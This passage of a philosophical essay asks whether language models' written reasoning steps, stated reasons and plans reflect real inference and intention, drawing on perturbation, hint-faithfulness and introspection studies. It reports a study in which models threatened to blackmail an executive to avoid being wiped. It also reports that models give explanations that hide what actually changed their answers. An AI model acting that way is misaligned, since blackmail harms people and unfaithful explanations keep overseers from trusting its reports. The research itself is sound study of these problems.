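In 1895, Lewis Carroll described a difficulty for accounts of this kind. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but asks Achilles why it must accept the conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise adds this to its premises and asks the same question. Similarly, if taking steps A to C to support line 1 means accepting a further premise, "Steps A to C support line 1", the model would then have to take all four sentences to support line 1. That would require another premise, and so on without end, so the model would never reach the diagnosis.

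Valaris finds the same problem in the idea that reasoners follow rules. Suppose the rule is that anyone who may believe p, and may believe that if p then q, may also believe q. To apply the rule to Socrates, a thinker has to infer what it permits in his case, and the rule was meant to explain inferences of that kind. According to Valaris, Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as a basic mental capacity that we can't analyse. Valaris would instead give up the rules and say that a reasoner thinks only about the subject matter and rules out ways it could be. These ways need not be complete or even consistent, which is why people can accept premises and miss what follows from them.

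### Bare and rich transitions

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offered a less demanding account in "Inferential Transitions" (2018). A bare inferential transition leads from one structured representation to another because their parts fit a rule built into the system. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so the rule doesn't become an extra premise and start a regress. The transition also differs from an association, because the rule applies to any content with the right form. "Salt" makes people think of "pepper" because the two often occur together. In a rich inferential transition, the thinker is also disposed to endorse the transition.

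To satisfy Boghossian's account, the model would need a state that represents the premises as supporting line 1 and that leads to line 1 without acting as another premise. There is no recognised method for finding such a state. A bare transition requires only that the model represent the parts of the premises and apply a general rule to them. Training would have put the rule into the weights, and it seems reasonable to count a rule acquired this way as built in. An investigator could test for such a rule by changing the topic of the premises, for example to a program that confuses streets with towns, or by replacing "parser" with an invented word.

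For a rich transition, the investigator could also ask the model whether step B supports line 1. A "yes" is weak evidence, because models are trained on many explanations of what supports what. It is stronger evidence if the model also rejects bad arguments, such as "The parser is 200 lines long, so it reads the month first".

### Disturbing the steps

All three accounts require the conclusion to depend on the premises. An investigator can check this by stopping the trace just before line 1, changing the earlier steps, and letting the model continue many times. She might delete a step, reverse its meaning, or replace it with meaningless filler. She can also have the model write the trace again from the start of a step, which researchers call resampling.

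Here are some invented results for steps B and C, with 100 runs in each row.

| What the investigator did | Runs that blamed the parser |
|---|---|
| Left both steps alone | 90 |
| Deleted B | 88 |
| Deleted C | 87 |
| Deleted both | 40 |
| Replaced both with rows of dots | 42 |
| Reversed both | 11 |

Deleting only step B changes the count by two runs, which could easily be chance. When step C is also missing, deleting step B reduces the count from 87 to 40, so the first test alone could wrongly suggest that step B was idle. The two steps give the model the same information about the parser, so it needs only one of them. With both deleted, the model still identifies the parser as the cause in 40 runs, probably because it can reread the program's code in the conversation.

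Replacing the steps with dots tests whether they help only by giving the model more computation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a 2024 study in which meaningless filler worked as well as written reasoning, on a task the model couldn't do without one or the other. In the invented example, the dots are no better than deletion, so the content of the steps seems to matter. The low count after reversal confirms this, and suggests that the model's answers depend more on its own notes than on the code.

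The dependence could still come from an association between the words "parser" and "month". To check, the investigator could replace both steps with "The old parser, which nobody uses now, stored the first number as the month". This sentence contains both words but doesn't support line 1.

She could also leave steps B and C as they are and add a function that swaps the day and month back before the program prints them. Both steps would still be true, but the parser's order would no longer explain the wrong dates. If the model still accepted step B but withdrew line 1, it would be responding to whether the premises support the conclusion, which is closer to what Boghossian requires.

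### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a score that allows for steps with overlapping information. An "aha moment" is a point where the model appears to stop and check its work. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, then added the words "The final result is" so that the model answered immediately. They measured how this affected the model's confidence in the answer it had given after the complete trace, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

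score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

The first effect shows whether the step is necessary, and the second shows whether it can lead the model to the answer without much help. If we delete step C instead of changing its numbers, the effects are 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 and 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. The score is about 0.26, even though deleting step C alone had little effect.

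Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks. When the researchers introduced errors before a correct check, the model sometimes still gave the wrong answer.

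A single low score can be misleading, but the researchers also removed many low-scoring steps at once. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened by removing low-scoring steps. It still solved 88% of the MATH test problems, using an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. This is good evidence that much of a trace can be unnecessary.

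The score probably makes too many steps look idle, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being scored. After step A, for example, the model can't yet reach the diagnosis, whether or not step A is accurate, so step A would score close to zero even if the diagnosis later depended on it. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average.

They also found a direction in the activations that affects whether a model uses a step. One test used competition problems that a small Qwen model had answered correctly even though the researchers had put an error into one of its steps. Pushing that step's activations along the direction made the model's answer wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a push in a random direction. This is some evidence of an internal difference between using a step and merely writing it. But the push made the model rely on mistaken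 steps and greatly increased its attention to them. So the direction seems to control how much weight a step gets, and the experiment gives no evidence that it represents the step as a good reason.

### Steps that come back

Deleting a sentence achieves little if the model soon writes it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a study of blackmail. In the scenario, an AI system that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models, and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

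They counted how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stopped coming back, which they call its resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs in which the content never returned with the outcomes when the sentence was present:

importance = D_KL[ p(outcome | content absent from here on) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present) ].

D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. The outcomes ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

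Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were more resilient and had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations, though they don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no role inside the models. The overlap between steps B and C is another reason for this caution. The emails already include Kyle's plan to wipe the model, so it may not need a sentence about survival to take survival into account.

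The larger effect of plans could partly result from how the researchers chose the runs. A run in which no plan to blackmail Kyle ever returns was probably heading for a different outcome anyway, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the missing sentence.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubts, alternatives or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the text immediately around the insertion, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own.

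The model has no record of who wrote a sentence, so the same words in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote them. The model's own sentences presumably have more effect because they fit the context better. In our example, a clumsy reversal of step B might therefore leave line 1 unchanged even if line 1 normally depends on step B. The investigator should try several wordings of the reversal that the model might have produced itself.

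In another experiment, Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to interview the applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier text had already settled. The sentence could still be the conclusion of an inference. If a model reliably draws the conclusion that its premises require, resampling from that point will nearly always produce the same conclusion, so the measured effect will be close to zero. Resampling is therefore better at finding where a model's decision is settled than at finding which sentences the model has inferred.

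### Steps that are not words

Some models reason in continuous vectors. In the COCONUT method, the model feeds its activations back in as the next input without first turning them into a word. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these vectors, which they call latent tokens, serve the same function as written steps. They swapped the steps between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so that each model continued from reasoning about a different question. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the swap.

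| Model | Written steps | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Exchanging written steps between questions changed 53% to 75% of the answers, but exchanging vectors changed only 8% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders. A trace made of such vectors would fail the basic test of dependence, because the model usually gives the same answer with another question's vectors.

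This doesn't show that vectors can never carry reasoning. The researchers trained these models to use vectors on logic puzzles, and the models may not have learned to use them for MMLU. On one set of planning problems, a much smaller model using COCONUT scored 96%, compared with 78% for the same kind of model reasoning in words.

The large effect of the written steps also doesn't show that the models were inferring. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that copied the answer letter from an exchanged trace would be right about a quarter of the time, which is close to the results for LLaMA 2 and Falcon. To separate copying from inference, one would have to remove the answer from each trace before exchanging it.

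### If the trace stores a computation

Even when a model depends on its written steps, it might not use them with the meaning a reader gives them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of her work every ten seconds and can add only one word between losses. She would write down what she needed in order to continue, but she might leave out most of her calculations and use abbreviations that only she understood.

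They think a language model is in the same position, since it needs only the text so far to produce the next token. On this view, the trace is the state of a computation, meaning the information the process needs to continue.

Levy and colleagues warn against two mistakes, which they illustrate with the Catalan numbers: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. A program can compute each of these from the ones before it. To get 42, it needs all the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't show the calculation:

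1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

It would therefore be a mistake to treat the list as a complete account of how the program reached 42, or to assume that the program must use the numbers as we do. A different program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract ten from each number before using it, and work just as well.

These mistakes have different consequences for the claim that a step expresses a judgment. If the trace is only incomplete, step B can still express the judgment that the parser stores the first number as the month. But we can't tell from the trace how the model reached that judgment, or whether something the trace omits, such as a hint in the prompt, influenced it. If the model uses a private code, step B may express no judgment about the parser, or a judgment with some other content. In the second Catalan program, "15" functions as 5. Anyone who attributes a belief-like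 state to the program should say that it represents the fourth number as 5, whatever it has written.

Storing information for later use doesn't by itself count against a step's being a judgment, since representationalists expect judgments to do that. Someone who writes "carry 3" while adding up a bill is both storing an intermediate result and recording what she has worked out. The argument undermines the claim that step B is a judgment about the parser only if the model uses step B in a way that doesn't fit its ordinary meaning.

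The investigator could test this by rewording steps B and C without changing their meaning. If the model still blames the parser in about 90 runs, it is using something that survives rewording, most likely the ordinary meaning. If the count falls to about 40, the model was relying on something specific to the original wording. In the invented results, reversing the steps also changed the diagnosis in the direction we would expect from their ordinary meaning.

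Levy and colleagues accept that a private code may be unlikely in practice. They hypothesise that learning from enormous amounts of ordinary language could incline models to store information in words with their usual meanings, and that an elaborate code might go against that training or require extra computation. This hypothesis is probably less reliable for models whose developers have trained them heavily for correct answers alone.

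### Whether to call it reasoning

Kempt and Lavie say that reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and that it can be purely behavioural. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults often use methods they don't fully understand. Models do something similar when they write out steps, test them and correct themselves. Kempt and Lavie therefore reject the comparison of language models to parrots, although they think models lack understanding and their reasoning is brittle.

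Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from definitions on which reasoning is thinking in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current text and returns probabilities for the next token. Training makes these probabilities match patterns in the data, and nothing in it guarantees that they will respect logic. He suggests measuring how closely they do so. If a conclusion y follows from a text x by some rule, then for a model that follows the rule

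p(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is small. Rewording x without changing its logic should also make little difference to the probabilities.

Many conclusions follow from the same premises, and they can't all have a probability close to 1, so the measure works better if we ask the model whether a given conclusion follows. Calling the model a Markov kernel means that what comes next depends only on the present state. That might also be true of people if we included everything about the present state of their brains, so the label doesn't settle whether the model reasons.

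Højer agrees with Kempt and Lavie that writing out steps helps models solve problems and that models still make logical mistakes. They disagree about whether a process can count as reasoning if it comes from learned patterns and isn't guaranteed to be logical. If Højer requires a guarantee, his standard seems too strict. He cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that rewording a choice shouldn't affect a rational person's decision, but they also showed that it often does, and most of us would still say that people reason.

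Kempt and Lavie have the opposite problem, because Ned Block's machine, which looks up all its replies, also solves problems. They could say that the machine doesn't solve them through its own intellectual capacity, but then reasoning is no longer purely behavioural, because we have to know how the machine produces its answers.

Højer prefers to say that models perform "inference", but only in the statistical sense of going from a sample to a generalisation or prediction. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from past records does this too, without taking anything to support anything else or even making a bare transition between structured thoughts.

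Experiments can address part of the dispute by testing how far a model's logical consistency extends. If the consistency depends on familiar patterns in the data, it should weaken when the subject or vocabulary is new, whereas if the model has learned a general rule, it should largely persist, even when the faulty component has a name nobody has used before. Most of the failures Højer cites come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not share them.

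## Testing whether a stated reason is the reason acted on

Line 4 reads "I changed the parser because it was reading the month first." Suppose the user's request had ended with "Dana thinks it's the parser", and that Dana, a colleague, is right. The parser was reading the month first, and the model did change it. Line 4 could still misstate why the model changed it. Perhaps the model changed the parser only because Dana blamed it, and would have changed the display code if she had blamed that instead.

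A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone knows it. The parser's fault is a justifying reason for changing the parser. The operative reason is the one that led the model to change it, which may have been the fault or Dana's opinion. The stated reason is the one in line 4. If the parser had really read the day first and the model had misread the code, nothing would have justified the change, but the model could still have acted on its stated reason.

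### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is the classic argument for treating the reasons people act on as causes. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a desire, or some other attitude in favour of acts of a certain kind, and believes that her act is of that kind. For line 4, the desire would be to get the dates right, and the belief would be that changing the parser does this. The model can leave the desire unstated because the user knows what she asked for.

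Many philosophers of the time thought that a reason explains an act by showing what made it sensible, and that causes don't come into it. Davidson agreed that reasons show this, but he argued that "because" must mean something more. Applied to line 4, the argument runs:

1. The model has two reasons to change the parser, the fault it found and Dana's opinion.
2. Either would make the change look sensible.
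3. The model may nevertheless have acted on only one of them.
4. So the reason it acted on must be related to the change in a way that the other isn't.
5. The most plausible relation is that the operative reason caused the change.

The last step depends on nobody having a better proposal, and George Wilson and Scott Sehon think they have one. They hold that a reason explains an act by identifying the agent's goal in doing it, and that this explanation isn't causal. To identify the goal, we ask what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the model would have changed the parser even if Dana had blamed the display code, it was presumably trying to remove the fault, whatever she thought. A follower of Davidson will ask what makes it true that the model would have done so, and will say that the answer must mention causes.

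An investigator can test the model before settling this dispute, because both sides would vary the fault and Dana's opinion separately and watch what the model changes. Afterwards, a causal theorist will still want to find the causal link inside the model, whereas for Sehon the pattern of behaviour may be enough.

Causation is also not enough, as Davidson himself pointed out in 1973. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His belief and his desire to save himself caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for a reason. Something similar could easily happen in a language model. If Dana's remark made the word "parser" more probable merely by putting it in the prompt, the remark helped to cause the edit, but her opinion was not the model's reason for it.

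### The hint experiment

Researchers test stated reasons by planting a possible influence and seeing whether the model mentions it. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
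4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose an investigator asks 200 questions and the hint changes 50 of the answers. If 15 of the 50 explanations mention the professor, the faithfulness rate is 15/50, or 30%. In the other 35 cases, the model may have given an argument from chemistry or history for an answer it would not have chosen without the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that paper showed that biasing features in a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of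 hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space.

Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 with twelve open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests several explanations, including a different judge and a possible update to the model. His hints were also more explicit, and one included an instruction to use the information.

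The type of hint also affects whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that result holds more widely, we shouldn't expect line 4 to mention Dana, whose hint was helpful.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

A trace might contain the sentence "The professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrive at B by a bad argument. Such a trace mentions the professor but doesn't present her opinion as the reason for the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three judges assess the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for telling phrases. The second did the same and passed any trace without such a phrase to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether, according to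 the trace, the answer depended on the hint. The table shows the percentage of cases that each judge counted as faithful.

| What the hint appealed to | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
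| What an automatic grader expects | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The judges disagreed most about the professor. In 883 cases, the second judge counted the trace as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. The choice of judge also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the second judge and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. The stricter question is the right one for our purposes, because a stated reason has to be a consideration the model presents as its reason.

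All these figures concern traces, but line 4 is in the final message to the user. When Young searched for keywords in both places, he found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence and then suppress it seems to go beyond the evidence, since a keyword can appear without any recognition of influence, and the prompt asked the models only to select an answer. But a user who sees line 4 and not the trace has much less evidence about the model's reasons.

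### Leaving a reason out and giving a false one

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiment fails to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. No short text could list everything that affected an answer, so an explanation may leave out the hint and still be right about the reasons it gives. They tested three small models, with hints that included a professor's opinion and an answer key in the question's data. By the usual measure, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful.

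They then replaced each of those explanations with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also trained the models to unlearn individual reasoning steps. In at least half of the explanations they could test this way for Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer. Many of the written reasons therefore seem to have had some connection to the answer, but that doesn't make them good descriptions of how the model reached it. Zhao and colleagues also found that many steps in ordinary traces have almost no effect.

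Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one of *k* explanations mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that the single explanations were merely incomplete. But suppose that a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations, whatever the question. The chance that at least one of 16 does so is

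1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A model could therefore get the high score while leaving the professor out almost seven times out of eight. Each explanation also comes from a separate run. If we treat each run as a separate thinker, a candid explanation from one doesn't make the others' explanations any better. The result does show that the models can mention the professor, but extra samples made little difference for the other two kinds of hint, which the models hardly ever mentioned.

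Their remaining argument is more persuasive. A hint can affect the answer by changing the trace, which then leads to a different answer. Zaman and Srivastava report that hints sometimes work in this way without appearing in the trace. There are two ways this could happen in our example:

- Dana's remark leads the model to open the parser first. It finds the fault there and changes the parser for that reason. Line 4 gives the operative reason, and the remark explains only how the model came to find it.
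- Dana's remark leads the model to "find" a fault in whichever component she names, and it then changes that component. Line 4 is a rationalisation, even if the supposed fault was a step on the way to the edit.

An investigator can tell the two cases apart by having Dana blame the display code, which works correctly. In the first case, the model should open the display code, find nothing wrong and move on to the parser. In the second, it will report a fault that isn't there. Young's hints always pointed to wrong answers, so a model that followed a hint and argued for its answer was probably closer to the second case.

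The faithfulness rate also ignores the 150 questions in the invented example on which the model kept its answer, although the hint may have made it more or less confident. Some of the 50 changes might have happened without the hint. If an irrelevant sentence in the same place had moved ten answers to the same options, only about 40 changes would be due to the professor's opinion. A hint may also influence an answer without being a reason for it, just as a tired judge may give a harsher sentence without taking her tiredness to justify it. An explanation that leaves out such an influence omits a cause but could still give all the reasons.

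### People who are wrong about their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Yet 40% of the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares these experiments with the ones with hints, because in both, people or models gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

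Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people make such mistakes because they often explain their own behaviour with ordinary theories about what makes people do things, which anybody else could apply equally well. In several of their studies, they asked people who had not taken part what would influence someone in that situation, and these observers gave much the same answers as the participants. A shopper names the knit as her reason for choosing the stockings because that is a usual reason for choosing stockings. Similarly, a model might write line 4 because a fault in a parser is the usual reason for changing it.

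Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experiments show an effect of position only when one compares groups of people. A shopper who chose the pair on the right could not make that comparison, and position may not have decided her choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argue that position was at most an indirect cause. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. A shopper who said "the last pair seemed at least as good" would have described her rule correctly without mentioning position.

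Smith and Miller's objection applies less to language models, because an investigator can give the same model the same question with and without the hint. Newell and Shanks's objection applies more directly, since Dana's remark might be an indirect cause in the same sense.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more reliably while doing a task than when asked afterwards why they did it. A trace is more like a report made during the task, and line 4 is more like one made afterwards. Young's comparison of traces with final answers fits this pattern, although a final answer could also omit the hint simply because nobody asked about it.

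### Whether false explanations count against attitudes

Models may act for reasons even if they often can't state them, as people sometimes do. The shoppers wanted good stockings and believed that the pair they chose was good, even though they were wrong about what had led them to that belief.

A false explanation may require beliefs. A shopper who wrongly thinks she chose something for its knit has a false belief about herself. If line 4 is the same kind of mistake, the model has a false belief about why it changed the parser. If line 4 is a lie, the model must have some idea of the real reason and intend to hide it. Someone who wants to use unfaithful explanations to show that models have no attitudes therefore can't consistently call them mistakes or lies. They should say that line 4 is wording that commonly follows an edit and expresses nothing.

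This last view is coherent, and the experiments with hints don't refute it, but they do make stated reasons weaker evidence. We have plenty of other evidence that the shoppers have beliefs and desires, while for a model that evidence has to come from its other behaviour or its internal states.

The sceptic's view would be more plausible if there were evidence that nothing inside the model constrains its explanations. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a likely example of an unconstrained explanation. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it had written it. The model described six stages, ending with a revision in which it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Almost any poet could have given the same description of almost any poem,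 and Comșa and Shanahan think the model was imitating such descriptions.

To test line 4, an investigator could insert into the conversation an edit the model did not make, then ask the model why it made that edit. If the model explains this edit as readily as its own, its explanations depend only on what is in the conversation. The investigator could also ask another model to explain the original edit from the same transcript. If the two explanations are equally accurate, the first model has shown no special knowledge of its reasons.

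Even that would mainly be evidence against self-knowledge. The case for attributing reasons to a model would suffer more if the considerations it mentions never affected what it does. The shopper who praised the knit would presumably have rejected a pair with a hole in it, so the quality of the knit could still affect the choice. If the model changed the parser equally often when the parser read the day first, and the same were true of every other reason it gave, attributing reasons to it would explain little of what it does.

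### Testing whether a model can observe its own states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes an experiment very like the one with the planted edit. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it usually called it an accident. He then repeated the test, adding a pattern of activations for "bread" while the model processed the text before the reply. The model now tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

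So the model's judgment about whether it meant the word depended partly on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was made up. In line 4, "I changed the parser" might likewise rest on stored information about what the model was going to do, while the words after "because" are a guess. People make similar mistakes. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen that face.

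Lindsey's main experiment tested whether models can detect a concept injected into their activations. He made the activation pattern for each concept by recording the activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and correctly identified the concept.

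Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength Lindsey tried. The production versions of Claude reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected. To check whether the patterns just made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model detected any of them, and even then it succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

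Later work confirms that models can detect injections but gives less reason to think that they can identify what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. The table shows each model's rates at its best-performing layer.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without an injection |
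|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, and its wrong guesses had no evident connection with what the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. The models' reports of injections should also be treated with some caution, since at one setting an injection led Qwen to claim in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands.

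*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing that a concept has been injected and naming that concept depend on largely separate mechanisms. The ability to notice an injection comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The later training also seems to suppress this ability. When the researchers removed an internal direction involved in refusing requests, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

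Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and put a sentence like "You are obsessed with bread" in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual.

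Singh and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues in which models learned to label how strongly an answer figured in their own activations. A simple classifier that was given only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. For the two kinds of label, it was right in 50% and 57% of cases, compared with 42% and 48% for Gemma. The models could therefore have based their labels on the names alone, which makes the results much weaker evidence of introspection than they first seemed.

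On their view, a model introspects in the strong sense only if its report depends on something an observer could not get from the input, which they call privileged access, and the model represents its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, gives a more favourable interpretation. It changed a model's activations while keeping the visible text the same, and found signs that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how it expresses that information before answering.

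Comșa and Shanahan ask for much less. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, then

P(i) ∝ exp(zᵢ / T),

so a low T makes the model choose its favourite tokens more often. At a low setting, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that its temperature was low, on the grounds that its recent answers had been consistent. At a high setting, the same prompt produced a muddled denial that it had a temperature.

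Critics reply that anyone could estimate a model's temperature from the text. Song and colleagues found that models' estimates follow the style of the text and not the actual setting, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they also found that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. The paper concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

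Line 4 can be true even if the model has no privileged access to its reasons. The model can find line 1 in its trace, just as a doctor who has forgotten why she prescribed a drug can find the reason in her notes. But such a report is only as reliable as the trace, and a user who can read the trace could have worked it out herself. A report can also be accurate by luck. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites Morris and Plunkett for the point that a model may describe an internal state correctly even though the description doesn't depend on that state. Line 4 would be an example if the model always explained changes to parsers this way and happened to be right this time.

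None of these experiments involves asking a model which considerations led it to a decision. A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues discuss, comes closest. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in their decisions. For example, a model might learn to give the price of a flat a lot of weight and its view very little. The models then reported these weights accurately, and the researchers took care to rule out that the models had inferred them from the input. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes know what counts in its decisions. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored knowledge of the model's preferences rather than from observing a decision being made. If so, the model could know that it usually trusts colleagues' diagnoses without knowing whether it trusted Dana's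 this time.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a decision and the report about it share computational structure inside the model, which would give more direct evidence about a single decision. For line 4, an investigator would look for the components that led the model to edit the parser and check whether the words after "because" also depend on them. Line 4 was a guess if the edit came from components that responded to Dana's remark and the explanation came from others that played no part in the edit.

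## Testing whether a stated plan is an intention

Line 3 reads "I will fix the parser, then rerun the tests." The "I will" could introduce a prediction, as in "I will be exhausted tomorrow". People can also want to do something without intending to, like a smoker who would love to quit but has no plans to. So a model that writes line 3 could be predicting that it will rerun the tests, expressing a wish to rerun them, or committing itself to rerunning them. The content of line 3 doesn't settle which of these the model is doing, if any.

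A prediction and an intention call for different responses to evidence that something may go wrong. Suppose the user tells the model, just after line 3, that it forgot the tests in half of its earlier runs. If line 3 was a prediction, the model should now think it less likely that it will rerun them, but it doesn't need to do anything else. If the model intends to rerun them, it has a reason to take precautions, such as adding the tests to its list of open tasks.

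### Anscombe's question

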